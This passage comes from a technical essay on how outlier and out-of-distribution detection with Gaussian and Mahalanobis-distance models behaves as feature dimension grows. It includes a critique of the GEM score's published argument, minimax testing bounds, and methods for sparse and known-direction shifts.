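The same fourth root appears when clustering unlabelled points from two Gaussians. The University of Edinburgh's *Lecture 4* (2019) derives it from distances between pairs of points. If the centres are $\Delta$ apart, two points from different Gaussians have a squared distance of about $2d + \Delta^2$, compared with about $2d$ for two points from the same Gaussian. Both squared distances vary by order $\sqrt d$, so sorting pairs by distance is reliable only if $\Delta$ grows faster than $d^{1/4}$.

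Arora and Kannan (2005), in *Learning mixtures of separated nonspherical Gaussians*, reach the same $d^{1/4}$ rate, up to logarithmic factors, for round Gaussians of equal size. An earlier algorithm by Sanjoy Dasgupta had required a separation of order $\sqrt d$. Arora and Kannan also note that a flat boundary midway between the centres can divide the groups at a much smaller separation, so the $d^{1/4}$ rate is a limit of methods that compare distances, not of the data.

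### When extra dimensions help

Holding $r$ fixed is a strong assumption because the average squared shift per coordinate, $r^2/d$, then shrinks as $d$ grows. If the shift is spread evenly, $r = 5$ moves each coordinate by 0.5 standard deviations in 100 dimensions, but by only 0.08 in 4,096.

Suppose instead that every coordinate shifts by the same amount $s$ in any dimension. Then $r = s\sqrt d$, and the ratio of signal to noise becomes

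$$\frac{r^2}{\sqrt{2d}} = s^2\sqrt{\frac d2}$$

which grows with $d$. With $s = 0.5$, AUROC rises from 64% in 10 dimensions to 87% in 100 and above 99.9% in 1,000. The noise grows exactly as before, but each new coordinate now also carries information about the outlier.

*The Sampling Distribution of the Log-Euclidean Distance Between Sample Correlation Matrices* (2026) works out both cases for a test for changes in the correlations among many variables. When every pair of variables shifts by a similar amount, the smallest shift per pair that the test detects half the time falls from 0.043 with 5 variables to 0.008 with 100. But for a market-wide change in correlations, the number of observations needed grows as $\sqrt d$. The batch calculation above gives the same rate, since $n r^2$ must grow as $\sqrt d$.

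Simulations in *Moment-Based Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Mixed Data* (2026) also show that detection can become harder or easier as dimension grows. The detection rate fell when all features shifted but the shift per feature shrank fast enough. It stayed high when the shifts shrank slowly enough for the combined signal to persist, and it generally rose when a subset of features shifted by a fixed amount.

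Some theorems guarantee perfect outlier detection in high dimensions, but their assumptions rule out a fixed separation. For example, *DOD* (2025) proves that its method separates outliers from the rest of the data as dimension grows, provided that the squared difference between the group means, divided by the number of features $d$, does not tend to zero. With a fixed separation $r$, this quantity is $r^2/d$, which does tend to zero, so the theorem does not conflict with the derivation above.

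A difference in spread also becomes easier to detect in more dimensions. Suppose that outliers have the same mean as ID inputs but a standard deviation 5% larger in every direction. Their average squared norm is then $1.1025\,d$, about $0.1\,d$ more than that of ID inputs, and this gap grows faster than the noise. AUROC is 56% in 10 dimensions, 94% in 1,000 and 99.9% in 4,096. Norm concentration helps here because each group's lengths cluster tightly around a different value. *Theory of high-dimensional outliers* (2019) derives a similar result for outliers that vary more than normal data in only some directions. If those directions make up a fixed share of the total, the extra squared distance is proportional to $d$, so adding dimensions makes the outliers easier to separate.

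The Gaussian model alone therefore doesn't predict that a wider network will detect outliers less well, because it doesn't specify how the separation changes with width.

### Falling to chance without reversing

*ICS for Multivariate Outlier Detection with Application to Quality Control* (Archimbaud, Nordhausen and Ruiz-Gazen, 2016) studies the fixed-separation case for factory testing, where a few parts are defective and most are good. In its model, most of the data follow one Gaussian, and the outliers form a fixed number $q$ of clusters with the same covariance but different means. The differences between the means lie in a subspace of at most $q$ dimensions, however many measurements there are.

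Their Proposition 1 concerns the squared Mahalanobis distance of an outlier minus that of a normal observation. As the dimension $d$ grows, the mean of this difference stays the same, its standard deviation approaches $2\sqrt d$, and its distribution approaches a Gaussian. They prove this both when the mean and covariance used to compute the distance come from the normal group alone and when they include the outliers.

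In one simulation of 1,000 observations, 20 were shifted by six standard deviations in one direction. The shifted points stood out clearly in a plot of the distances in 6 dimensions, but became harder to pick out in 25 and then 50. A larger simulation used five kinds of outlier and a Mahalanobis distance threshold meant to flag 2% of normal data. On average, this threshold caught 94% of outliers in 6 dimensions, 73% in 25 and 52% in 50.

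These averages do not directly test the formulas above, because the team estimated the covariance from data that included the outliers, and some outliers differed in spread, with or without a shift in position. For a pure shift of six with a known mean and covariance, the exact distributions give catch rates of over 99%, 93% and 80%. AUROC in 50 dimensions would still be about 98%. The simulation therefore shows detection beginning to deteriorate, in far fewer dimensions than most image networks use.

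Archimbaud and colleagues misdescribe the limit, however. In their introduction they write that the probability of an outlier having the larger distance "decreases toward zero when the dimension increases". This probability is AUROC, and for a single cluster at separation $r$ their own proposition gives

$$P(\text{outlier has the larger distance}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{r^2}{2\sqrt d}\right) \to \Phi(0) = \frac12$$

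The fraction inside $\Phi$, which is the gap measured in standard deviations, tends to zero. When the gap is negligible compared with the noise, the two observations are almost equally likely to have the larger distance.

A limit of zero would mean that almost every outlier lies closer to the centre than almost every normal observation. Reversing the score to flag the smallest distances would then give an excellent detector. At a limit of one half, reversing the score would not help, because the distances contain almost no information about which inputs are outliers.

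Under this model, AUROC stays above 50% and FPR95 below 95% in any number of dimensions. In the rotated coordinates, the first coordinate is normal with the same spread in both groups, but centred on 0 for ID inputs and on $r$ for outliers. The interval from $-t$ to $t$ always contains more of the ID distribution than of the outlier distribution, because the ID distribution peaks in the middle of the interval. The square of this coordinate therefore exceeds any given positive value more often for outliers. The remaining coordinates add an independent amount with the same distribution in both groups, which preserves the ordering. So at every positive threshold, the detector flags a larger share of outliers than of ID inputs, which implies both bounds.

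An AUROC well below 50% on a real benchmark must therefore have another cause. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) measured an AUROC of 32.6% with a Mahalanobis-based detector on scanned documents. The test treated memos as outliers, but both the network's training data and the data used to fit the detector contained memos. After Balachandran removed the memos from both and retrained the network, the AUROC on memos was 91.1%.

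## The published argument that outliers come to look in-distribution

Morteza and Li conclude that, at a fixed separation, outliers become harder to detect as the feature space gains dimensions. This is correct for the Gaussian model they study, and their simulation shows it. The random variation in squared distance grows with dimension, as derived above, which is enough to account for the simulation. Morteza and Li instead explain the result by saying that outliers move away from the origin as dimension grows, so a detector may accept them. This explanation fails because moving away from the origin brings an outlier no closer to any class.

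### The GEM score

Morteza and Li start from the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis detector and take all $C$ classes to be equally common. Writing $m_c(x)$ for the Mahalanobis distance from $x$ to the mean of class $c$, the density of the ID data is

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{C\sqrt{(2\pi)^d\,|\Sigma|}}\;\sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{-m_c(x)^2/2}$$

Their score, GEM (Gaussian mixture based energy measurement), is the logarithm of the sum. With the sign flipped so that higher means more foreign, it is

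$$s_{\text{GEM}}(x) = -\log \sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{-m_c(x)^2/2}$$

The factor in front of the sum is the same for every input, so $s_{\text{GEM}}(x)$ equals $-\log p(x)$ minus a constant. Thresholding GEM therefore classifies every input the same way as thresholding the ID density (the paper's Lemma 1). If some classes are more common than others, weighting each term by its class's frequency restores this equivalence.

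The softmax probability has no such link to density. Morteza and Li illustrate this with two classes on a line, centred at 2 and −2 with a standard deviation of 1. At $x = 6$, far outside both classes, the softmax probability of the right-hand class is almost 1. At $x = 0$, halfway between the classes, it is 0.5. A detector that scores points by their highest softmax probability would rate 6 as more in-distribution than 0, although the density at 0 is about 800 times higher.

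GEM differs much less from the nearest-mean Mahalanobis score. It equals half the smallest squared distance minus a correction between 0 and $\log C$, which is 2.3 for 10 classes and 4.6 for 100. In 512 dimensions, half the squared distance of an ID input from its own class mean has a standard deviation of 16, so the correction rarely changes a decision. On CIFAR-10, Morteza and Li measured an average FPR95 of 37.2% for GEM and 37.0% for the nearest-mean score, and on CIFAR-100 the two were even closer.

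GEM's score matches the density only if the classes are Gaussian. In a toy example, *ConjNorm* (2024) replaced a mixture of two Gaussians with a mixture of a Gaussian and a gamma distribution, which is skewed, and GEM no longer followed the density. Müller and Hein found that the features of real networks can also depart from the Gaussian model. Even a perfect match would not make GEM the best possible detector, because low ID density is only one way an outlier can differ from the training data.

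### Two bounds on the average score

Theorem 1 concerns the sum inside the logarithm,

$$g(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{-m_c(x)^2/2}$$

which is larger for more familiar inputs. The outliers follow one more Gaussian with the same covariance. Let $\alpha_c$ be half the Mahalanobis distance between the outliers' mean and the mean of class $c$. The first bound limits how familiar outliers look on average:

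$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[g] \;\le\; \sum_{c=1}^{C}\Big(P(\text{an outlier lies farther than } \alpha_c \text{ from its own mean}) + e^{-\alpha_c^2/2}\Big)$$

The proof splits the outliers into two groups for each class. By the triangle inequality, an outlier within $\alpha_c$ of its own mean must be at least $\alpha_c$ from the class mean, so its term in the sum is at most $e^{-\alpha_c^2/2}$. For the remaining outliers, the proof uses only the bound of 1 on each term.

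The second bound limits the difference $D$ between the average for ID inputs and the average for outliers:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[g] \;\le\; \sum_{c=1}^{C}\alpha_c$$

Each term of $g$ lies between 0 and 1, so its average differs between two distributions by at most their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If both distributions are Gaussian with the same covariance, Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by half the Mahalanobis distance between their means.

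Morteza and Li use the bounds to describe the effect of separation. As the outliers' mean moves away from every class, the first bound tends to zero, so outliers look less and less familiar. As it approaches the class means, the second bound tends to zero, so the averages become equal. Both conclusions are right. (Their Corollary 1 restates the bounds with $\alpha$ as the full distance, and the first one then fails. For one class in one dimension at a distance of 4, the average is 0.013 and the supposed upper limit is 0.0004. With half the distance, as in the theorem, the limit still goes to zero.)

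### The argument about dimension and the simulation

To study the effect of dimension, Morteza and Li place the outliers' mean at the origin and every class mean at the same distance from it. The squared norm of an outlier then follows a chi-square distribution with mean $d$, so the outliers' high-probability region will "concentrate away from the origin" as $d$ grows. They infer from this, without proof, that the detector may misclassify outliers as in-distribution.

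They then test the claim by simulation. The ID data are 20,000 samples from either 10 or 100 Gaussian classes with unit variance in every direction. The class means lie at distance $r$ from the origin and at right angles to one another, so any two are $\sqrt2\,r$ apart. The outliers have the same spread and are centred on the origin. The detector knows the true means and covariance, so estimation error and imperfect training cannot cause its failures.

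With $r = 10$, FPR95 rose as the dimension went from 100 to 1,000, and it was higher with 100 classes than with 10. Two other experiments used 512 dimensions. In the first, FPR95 rose steadily as the number of classes went from 10 to 100. In the second, it fell as $r$ increased, and the difference between 10 and 100 classes disappeared at large separations. Each curve is an average over five runs.

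### Moving outward does not mean moving closer

In 100 dimensions, outliers spreading out from the origin reach the sphere of radius 10 where the class means lie, since their typical norm is $\sqrt{100} = 10$, but they are not near the class means. A typical outlier is 14.1 from any given class mean, while a typical ID input is 10 from its own. The argument about the origin is easy to believe because it fits a low-dimensional picture, in which some outliers should run into the classes as they spread.

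In general, for an outlier $x$ and any class mean $\mu_c$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mu_c\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x\rVert^2 + \lVert\mu_c\rVert^2 = d + r^2$$

because the cross term averages zero. For an ID input, the expected squared distance to its own mean is $d$. The difference is $r^2$ in every dimension. Outliers move outwards because they gain many small components, nearly all of them perpendicular to the line from the origin to $\mu_c$. Along that line, an outlier's component is still normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and it would have to be about 10 for the outlier to look like a member of the class.

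ID inputs also move away from the origin as the dimension grows. Their expected squared norm is $d + r^2$, so in 1,000 dimensions they typically lie 33.2 from the origin, while the outliers lie 31.6 from it. If greater distance from the origin made an input look more familiar, the ID inputs would always look more familiar than the outliers.

*VAE with Hyperspherical Coordinates* (2026) makes a related argument about anomaly detection with variational autoencoders, which encode inputs as approximately Gaussian vectors. It starts from the common assumption that anomalies lie in the tail of the normal data. It then argues that normal and abnormal inputs are harder to separate because the norm of a high-dimensional Gaussian vector has very short tails. But short tails alone do not make separation harder, because tightly clustered ID scores help a detector as long as outliers score somewhere else.

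### What the bounds leave out

Neither half of Theorem 1 supports the claim about dimension. The first bound depends on $d$ through the probability that an outlier lies farther than $\alpha_c$ from its own mean. With $r = 10$, $\alpha_c$ is 5. In 10 dimensions, about 0.5% of outliers lie farther out, and the bound is about 0.005 per class. In 100 dimensions, practically all of them do, so the bound exceeds 1 per class, which is uninformative because no term of $g$ can be larger than 1. The bound gets worse with dimension even though the true average per class falls from about $4\times10^{-13}$ in 10 dimensions to about $10^{-26}$ in 100.

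The second bound does not contain $d$, and it is uninformative at the separation in the simulation, where it equals $5C$. Since $g$ lies between 0 and $C$, $D$ can never exceed $C$. The appendix gives an alternative bound for large separations that is below $C$, but at $r = 10$ it is lower by only about $10^{-22}$ per class.

### Why a shrinking D proves nothing

$D$ itself does fall with dimension, and very fast. Morteza and Li express it in terms of $A_\gamma$, the average of $e^{-\lVert x-\nu\rVert^2/2}$ when $x$ is a Gaussian sample whose mean lies at distance $\gamma$ from $\nu$:

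$$D = A_0 - A_r + (C-1)\,(A_{\sqrt2\,r} - A_r)$$

The first term comes from ID inputs and their own class, and $A_{\sqrt2\,r}$ from ID inputs and the other classes. The terms with $A_r$ come from the outliers. Morteza and Li do not evaluate $A_\gamma$, but it is a standard integral. For a single coordinate with mean $a$ and variance 1, the average of $e^{-x^2/2}$ is $e^{-a^2/4}/\sqrt2$. Multiplying over $d$ coordinates gives

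$$A_\gamma = 2^{-d/2}\,e^{-\gamma^2/4}$$

and therefore

$$D = 2^{-d/2}\Big[\,1 - e^{-r^2/4} - (C-1)\big(e^{-r^2/4} - e^{-r^2/2}\big)\Big]$$

The bracketed term does not depend on $d$. The factor $2^{-d/2}$ is about $10^{-15}$ in 100 dimensions and $3\times10^{-151}$ in 1,000, so $D$ is nearly zero.

The factor applies to ID inputs and outliers alike, so it does not show that the detector collapses. Multiplying every value of $g$ by $2^{d/2}$ would make $D$ the same in all dimensions without changing any decision, because the threshold would be multiplied by the same number. This rescaling changes $D$ but not FPR95 or AUROC, which depend only on how the scores rank the inputs.

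Comparing the averages by their ratio removes the units. For a single class the ratio is

$$\frac{A_0}{A_r} = e^{r^2/4}$$

which is about $7\times10^{10}$ at $r = 10$, again in every dimension. But the ratio is no better as a measure of detection. It stays constant while FPR95 for a single class rises from under 1% in 100 dimensions to about 31% in 1,000.

Averages of $g$ are a poor guide to whether the detector can tell a typical outlier from a typical ID input, because a few rare inputs dominate them. In 100 dimensions, a typical ID input has a squared distance of 100 from its class mean, which makes $g$ about $e^{-50}$, or $2\times10^{-22}$. The average is about $9\times10^{-16}$, over four million times larger. Most of it comes from inputs with squared distances near 50, and only about one input in 100,000 lies that close.

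### An outlier gets its pick of the classes

The formula for $D$ also fails to explain the effect of the number of classes. Morteza and Li point out that the term with $C - 1$ lowers $D$, so more classes should make detection worse. The direction is right, but at $r = 10$, going from 10 to 100 classes lowers $D$ by only about one part in a billion, so something else must cause the increase in FPR95 in their simulation.

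The cause is the minimum in the nearest-mean score, which GEM follows closely. A detector compares each outlier with all the classes and keeps the most favourable result. Let $u_c$ be the outlier's component in the direction of class mean $c$. Then

$$\lVert x - \mu_c\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 + r^2 - 2r\,u_c$$

The class means are at right angles, so the components $u_1, \dots, u_C$ are independent standard normal variables. The nearest class is the one with the largest component, and its squared distance averages

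$$d + r^2 - 2r\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_c u_c\big]$$

*Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives the average difference between the largest and smallest of $n$ standard normal values as 3.078 for $n = 10$ and 5.015 for $n = 100$. By symmetry, the largest value averages half of that, 1.54 and 2.51. With $r = 10$, chance therefore reduces the outlier's squared distance by about 31 for 10 classes and about 50 for 100.

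ID inputs get no such discount. Each is on average $2r^2 = 200$ farther, in squared distance, from any other class mean than from its own, and random variation almost never makes up that much. The gap between the average scores of outliers and ID inputs thus falls from 100 with one class to about 69 with 10 classes and 50 with 100. The standard deviation of the ID scores is 14 in 100 dimensions, 32 in 512 and 45 in 1,000. Together, these figures give roughly the following values of FPR95 for the nearest-mean score:

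| Dimension $d$ | 1 class | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | under 1% | under 1% | 2% |
| 512 | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 31% | 55% | 72% |

The table shows both trends from the simulation. The gap stays constant down each column while the noise grows, and it shrinks across each row while the noise hardly changes. The published plot's vertical axis is labelled up to 70%, which is consistent with the last row.

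The same calculation explains why the number of classes stops mattering at large separations. The discount grows in proportion to $r$, but the gap without it grows as $r^2$. At $r = 20$, the gap is about 338 with 10 classes and 300 with 100, and both are many times the noise in 512 dimensions. Each added class also reduces the gap by less than the one before. With 1,000 classes at $r = 10$, the gap would be about 35.

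When the separation is small and there are many classes, the discount can exceed $r^2$. At $r = 4$ with 100 classes, the discount is about 20 and $r^2$ is 16, so the average outlier scores as slightly more familiar than the average ID input. This reversal cannot happen in the single-class model. It comes from placing the outliers in the middle of many classes, not from high dimension.

Real networks show a similar contrast between inputs with one clearly nearest class and inputs without one. *MahaVar* (2026) sorts each input's Mahalanobis distances to all class means, using networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For ID inputs, the smallest distance was far below the second smallest, and the rest soon levelled off. For outliers, the smallest distance stood out less, and the distances varied less from class to class. The paper adds this variance to the usual score. The Gaussian model supports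 this, because the term $\lVert x\rVert^2$, which carries the noise that grows with dimension, is the same for every class and cancels when one squared distance is subtracted from another.

### Class counts on real images

Morteza and Li say that their simulation agrees with their results on photographs, where GEM's FPR95 was 37% with the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 57% with the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. This agreement is weak evidence for the mechanism because the two networks also differed in how well their features separated the training classes. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified 5% of its own test images, and the CIFAR-100 network misclassified 24%.

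In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) varied the number of classes more directly. They trained the same type of network on random subsets of ImageNet, with 700 images per class, and used the highest softmax probability to detect outliers. FPR95 rose from 17% with 50 classes to 77% with 1,000. They attributed the rise to the boundary between ID and OOD data becoming more complex with more classes, and found that sorting the classes into a few broad groups helped. The luckiest-class calculation does not apply to their result, because a softmax probability is not a distance, but an outlier still has more chances to resemble a class when there are more of them.

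Other benchmarks change several things along with the class count. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) defines four food-sorting tasks that range from 7 types of almond product to 324 classes of food. As the number of classes rises, the number of training images grows from about 9,400 to 291,600, and the near-OOD test set shrinks from 380 classes to 63 because foods used as training classes cannot also serve as outliers. Comparing these tasks therefore cannot isolate the effect of the number of classes. In the simulation, every new class is at right angles to all the others and at the same distance from the outliers, but a trained network may arrange its classes quite differently.

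## What is lost by not knowing which direction to look in

In the single-class Gaussian model, squared distance gets worse at separating outliers from ID inputs as the dimension grows, even though the two groups overlap no more. With a separation of 5, a detector given the direction of the shift has an AUROC of 99.98% in any number of dimensions, while squared distance has an AUROC of 58% in 4,096 dimensions because it is sensitive to shifts in every direction.

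### Detection with a known direction

Let $u = \mu/r$ be the vector of length 1 that points along the shift, and let the score be the component $u\cdot x$. This component is normal with variance 1 in both groups, with mean 0 for ID inputs and mean $r$ for outliers. An outlier's score minus an ID input's score therefore has mean $r$ and variance 2, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

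When the direction of the shift is known, detection performance does not depend on the dimension $d$. At a separation of $r = 5$, FPR95 is 0.04% with the known direction and 91.4% with squared distance in 4,096 dimensions. An AUROC of 95% requires a separation of 2.3 with the known direction and 14.7 with squared distance.

No score can do better than $u\cdot x$. The log of the ratio of outlier density to ID density is $r\,(u\cdot x) - r^2/2$, which rises with $u\cdot x$, so a threshold on $u\cdot x$ is also a threshold on the ratio. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, such a test catches at least as many outliers as any other test with the same false alarm rate.

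A detector can work well with only a rough idea of the shift's direction. If it measures along a line at an angle $\theta$ to the shift, the separation along that line is $r\cos\theta$. At $r = 5$, AUROC is still 96% when the direction is off by 60°, and 73% when it is off by 80°. In 4,096 dimensions, any direction within about 87° of the shift does better than squared distance. But a random direction comes that close only about once in 5,000 tries, because nearly all directions are within a few degrees of perpendicular to the shift.

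Even in one dimension, not knowing the sign of the shift makes detection less accurate. In an example from Li and colleagues, ID data are centred on 0 and outliers on 2, both with variance 1. A detector that fits the ID data correctly flags values far from 0 on either side and has an AUROC of 85.5%. A detector that wrongly places the ID mean far to the left flags only large values, but its AUROC is higher, at 92.1%, because the outliers happen to be on the right.

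### The price of guarding against every direction

Suppose now that the shift has length $r$ but all directions are equally likely. The best score on average is again the ratio of the outlier density to the ID density, with the outlier density averaged over directions:

$$\ell(x) = e^{-r^2/2}\;\underset{u}{\text{average}}\; e^{\,r\,u\cdot x}$$

This average depends only on the length of $x$ and increases with it, so ranking inputs by $\ell$ is the same as ranking them by squared distance. Squared distance is therefore the best possible detector when nothing is known about the direction. It also performs equally well in every direction, so a detector that does better in some directions must do worse in others. At a separation of 5 in 4,096 dimensions, no detector can guarantee an FPR95 below 91.4%.

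Statisticians call this worst-case analysis minimax testing. Baraud (2000), in *Non asymptotic minimax rates of testing in signal detection*, which builds on a series of papers by Ingster from 1993, asks how long a shift must be before any test can promise to find it. Let $\alpha$ be the share of false alarms and $\delta$ the share of missed outliers. If

$$r^2 \le \sqrt{2d\,\ln\!\big(1 + 4(1-\alpha-\delta)^2\big)}$$

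then every test with false-alarm rate $\alpha$ misses at least a share $\delta$ of outliers for some shift of length $r$. The shortest shift that a test can promise to find therefore grows at least as fast as $d^{1/4}$. Squared distance achieves this rate, as Baraud also shows. With 5% false alarms and half of the outliers missed, the bound is about 8.3 in 4,096 dimensions, and squared distance needs a separation of about 12.3.

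The rate can be derived by shifting every coordinate by $r/\sqrt d$ up or down at random. Let $\ell$ now be the density ratio averaged over all choices of signs. Over ID inputs, $\ell$ has mean 1, and its mean square is the average of $e^{\mu\cdot\mu'}$ over two independently drawn shifts $\mu$ and $\mu'$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[\ell^2] = \cosh\!\left(\frac{r^2}{d}\right)^{d} \le e^{\,r^4/(2d)}$$

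Two such shifts are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, which keeps the average small. If $r$ is much smaller than $d^{1/4}$, the exponent is close to zero and $\ell$ is close to 1 for almost every input. The averaged outlier density is then nearly the same as the ID density, so no test can reliably tell them apart. Setting the right-hand side equal to $1 + 4(1-\alpha-\delta)^2$ gives the bound above.

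These results assume equal noise in every coordinate. Laurent, Loubes and Marteau (2009), in *Non asymptotic minimax rates of testing in signal detection with heterogeneous variances*, let coordinate $j$ have its own standard deviation $\sigma_j$ and find that

$$\Big(\sum_j \sigma_j^4\Big)^{1/2}$$

takes the place of $\sqrt d$. Suppose that 50 of 4,096 features have a standard deviation of 1 and the rest have 0.1. The sum is then 50.4, so the required shift is about the same as in 50 equally noisy dimensions. This applies to unscaled Euclidean distance and to shifts of a given length in the original units. Whitening raises every standard deviation to 1 and restores the full count of 4,096, but it also lengthens any shift in the quiet features tenfold.

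### Shifts confined to a few coordinates

Partial knowledge of the direction makes smaller shifts detectable. If the shift affects a single unknown coordinate, the detector has only $d$ coordinates to check and can use the largest absolute value among them as its score. In an ID input, that value is about $\sqrt{2\ln d}$, so a shifted coordinate stands out once its shift is somewhat larger. This threshold grows very slowly, from 3.0 in 100 dimensions to 4.1 in 4,096 and 5.3 in a million, while $d^{1/4}$ grows from 3.2 to 8 to 31.6.

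The maximum works well only if almost all of the shift is in one coordinate. The table gives FPR95 when a separation of 5 in 4,096 dimensions is divided equally among different numbers of coordinates.

| Coordinates that share the shift | Shift in each | Largest coordinate | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 25% | 91% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 60% | 91% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 84% | 91% |
| 25 | 1.0 | 94% | 91% |
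| 4,096 | 0.08 | 95% | 91% |

A detector can use both scores and allot half of the permitted false alarms to each. Laurent and colleagues prove that this combination finds sparse shifts at close to the best possible rate. In the first row of the table, the combined detector would miss about 30% of the outliers.

Some shifts fall between these extremes, affecting many coordinates but each too weakly to stand out. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, study a test for this case based on an idea of the statistician John Tukey. In Tukey's example, a psychologist runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 12.5 expected by chance alone. Higher criticism makes the same comparison at many significance levels. For each level, it takes the share of coordinates that are significant, subtracts the share expected by chance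 and divides by the standard deviation. The score is the largest of these results.

If the shift per coordinate is less than half of $\sqrt{2\ln d}$, the most informative cut-off is surprisingly strict, at twice the shift. Only a small fraction of shifted coordinates reach it, but a much smaller fraction of unshifted ones do, so the excess is easier to see than at a lower cut-off.

Donoho and Jin let $d^{1-\beta}$ coordinates shift upwards by $\sqrt{2a\ln d}$ each, where $\beta$ is between 1/2 and 1. As $d$ grows, reliable detection is possible if $a$ exceeds

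$$a^*(\beta) = \begin{cases}\beta - \tfrac12 & \text{if } \tfrac12 < \beta \le \tfrac34\\[2pt] \big(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\,\big)^2 & \text{if } \tfrac34 < \beta < 1\end{cases}$$

and impossible if $a$ is below it. Higher criticism succeeds everywhere above this boundary without knowing $a$ or $\beta$. The maximum needs the second formula for all $\beta$, so it is just as good for the sparsest shifts and worse for the others. For example, with about 250 shifted coordinates out of a million, the boundary is at a shift of 1.7 standard deviations for higher criticism and 1.9 for the maximum. The boundary is sharp only in the limit, but simulations in Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, show the test working at finite size. With a million coordinates and a thousandth of them shifted by 2, the scores were well separated from those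 of unshifted data.

These methods depend on the choice of coordinate axes, which is their weak point for network features. Rotating the features leaves squared distance unchanged but can turn a shift in one coordinate into a small shift in all of them. Whitening does not determine the axes, because whitened features are still white after any rotation. There is reason to expect sparse shifts in genetics, where each coordinate is one gene, but in a feature vector, sparsity along the chosen axes is an assumption that needs to be checked on real outliers.

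### When the data reveal the direction

Clustering shows how much a method gains when it can learn the relevant directions. For a mixture of $k$ round Gaussians, projecting the data first lowers the required separation from the earlier $d^{1/4}$ to $k^{1/4}$, as shown in the University of Edinburgh's *Best-fit Subspaces and Singular Value Decomposition (3)* (2019). Blum, Hopcroft and Kannan's textbook *Foundations of Data Science* covers the same problem. *Polynomial Learning of Distribution Families* credits the improved condition to Vempala and Wang (2002).

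The projection uses the $k$-dimensional subspace that fits the data best, which singular value decomposition finds. For a round Gaussian with centre $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the mean squared component along a unit vector $v$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot x)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + (v\cdot\mu)^2$$

The noise contributes $\sigma^2$ in every direction, so only the centres make some directions fit the data better than others. With enough data, the best-fitting $k$-dimensional subspace contains all $k$ centres. Projecting onto it preserves the distances between the centres and leaves the noise at $\sigma^2$ per direction, but reduces the number of noisy directions from $d$ to $k$. For two clusters in 4,096 dimensions, the required separation falls from 8 to 1.2, up to constant factors.

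Clustering can find the direction that separates two groups because the data contain both groups, and the gap between them adds variance along that direction. An OOD detector cannot use this method because its training data contain no outliers. Principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks directions by variance, can find where the ID data vary most, but the outliers may differ from the ID data in another direction. If the ID data have been whitened, their variance is the same in every direction, so PCA cannot rank the directions.

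### Fewer dimensions alone do not help

If extra dimensions are the problem, discarding most of them looks like a solution. But a projection onto $q$ randomly chosen directions discards signal as well as noise. On average, it keeps a share $q/d$ of the squared shift, while the standard deviation of the ID scores falls only from $\sqrt{2d}$ to $\sqrt{2q}$. The signal-to-noise ratio becomes

$$\frac{r^2\,q/d}{\sqrt{2q}} = \frac{r^2}{\sqrt{2d}}\,\sqrt{\frac qd}$$

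which is always lower than before. Projecting from 4,096 to 64 random dimensions divides it by 8, and AUROC at a separation of 5 falls from 58% to 51%. If the 64 dimensions contain the whole shift, AUROC is instead about 91%.

More generally, if the $q$ retained dimensions contain a share $f$ of the squared shift, the ratio is multiplied by $f\sqrt{d/q}$. Reducing the dimension therefore helps only if

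$$f > \sqrt{q/d}$$

For 64 dimensions out of 4,096, this means at least an eighth of the squared shift. A random choice contains about a sixty-fourth.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that a random projection, suitably rescaled, preserves all distances among $n$ points to within a relative error $\varepsilon$, using on the order of $\ln n/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions. But at a separation of 5 in 4,096 dimensions, an outlier's squared distance exceeds that of an ID input by only 0.6% on average. Preserving this difference requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.006, which makes $1/\varepsilon^2$ about 27,000, far more than the original number of dimensions.

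### Several outliers from one source

Scoring inputs in batches can raise the separation even when some of the inputs are ID. If a share $f$ of the $m$ inputs in a batch comes from a single OOD source and the rest are ID, the separation is $f\sqrt m\,r$. At $r = 5$, a batch of 100 inputs with 30 from a faulty camera has a separation of 15, the same as the nine outliers in the earlier example.

The effect of not knowing the direction is clearer when the shift is weak. At $r = 1$ in 4,096 dimensions, a detector that uses squared distance needs about 216 outliers per batch to reach an AUROC of 95%, while one that uses the known direction of the shift needs only six.

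Once someone has identified a few outliers, their average gives an estimate of the direction, and the detector can use it to score later inputs one at a time. The average of $m$ outliers consists of the shift plus noise of length about $\sqrt{d/m}$, so the cosine of its angle to the true shift is about

$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + d/m}}$$

At $r = 5$ in 4,096 dimensions, estimating the direction of the shift from a single identified outlier gives an AUROC of 61%, slightly better than squared distance. Ten outliers give 80%, and 100 give 98.5%. These figures hold only for later outliers from the same source. If another source shifts inputs in an unrelated direction, that direction will be almost perpendicular to the estimated one, and AUROC will be close to 50%.

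### Relevant and irrelevant dimensions

Adding a dimension improves detection if it carries enough of the shift. Suppose that the shift along the new dimension is $s$. The ratio $r^2/\sqrt{2d}$ rises if

$$s^2 > \frac12\cdot\frac{r^2}{d}$$

so the new dimension helps whenever its squared shift is more than half the average of the existing ones. At a separation of 5 in 4,096 dimensions, a shift of 0.055 standard deviations is enough. If instead some dimensions carry an equal shift and the others none, the number of relevant dimensions must grow in proportion to $\sqrt d$ to keep detection steady. Doubling the width of the feature vector then requires about 41% more relevant dimensions.

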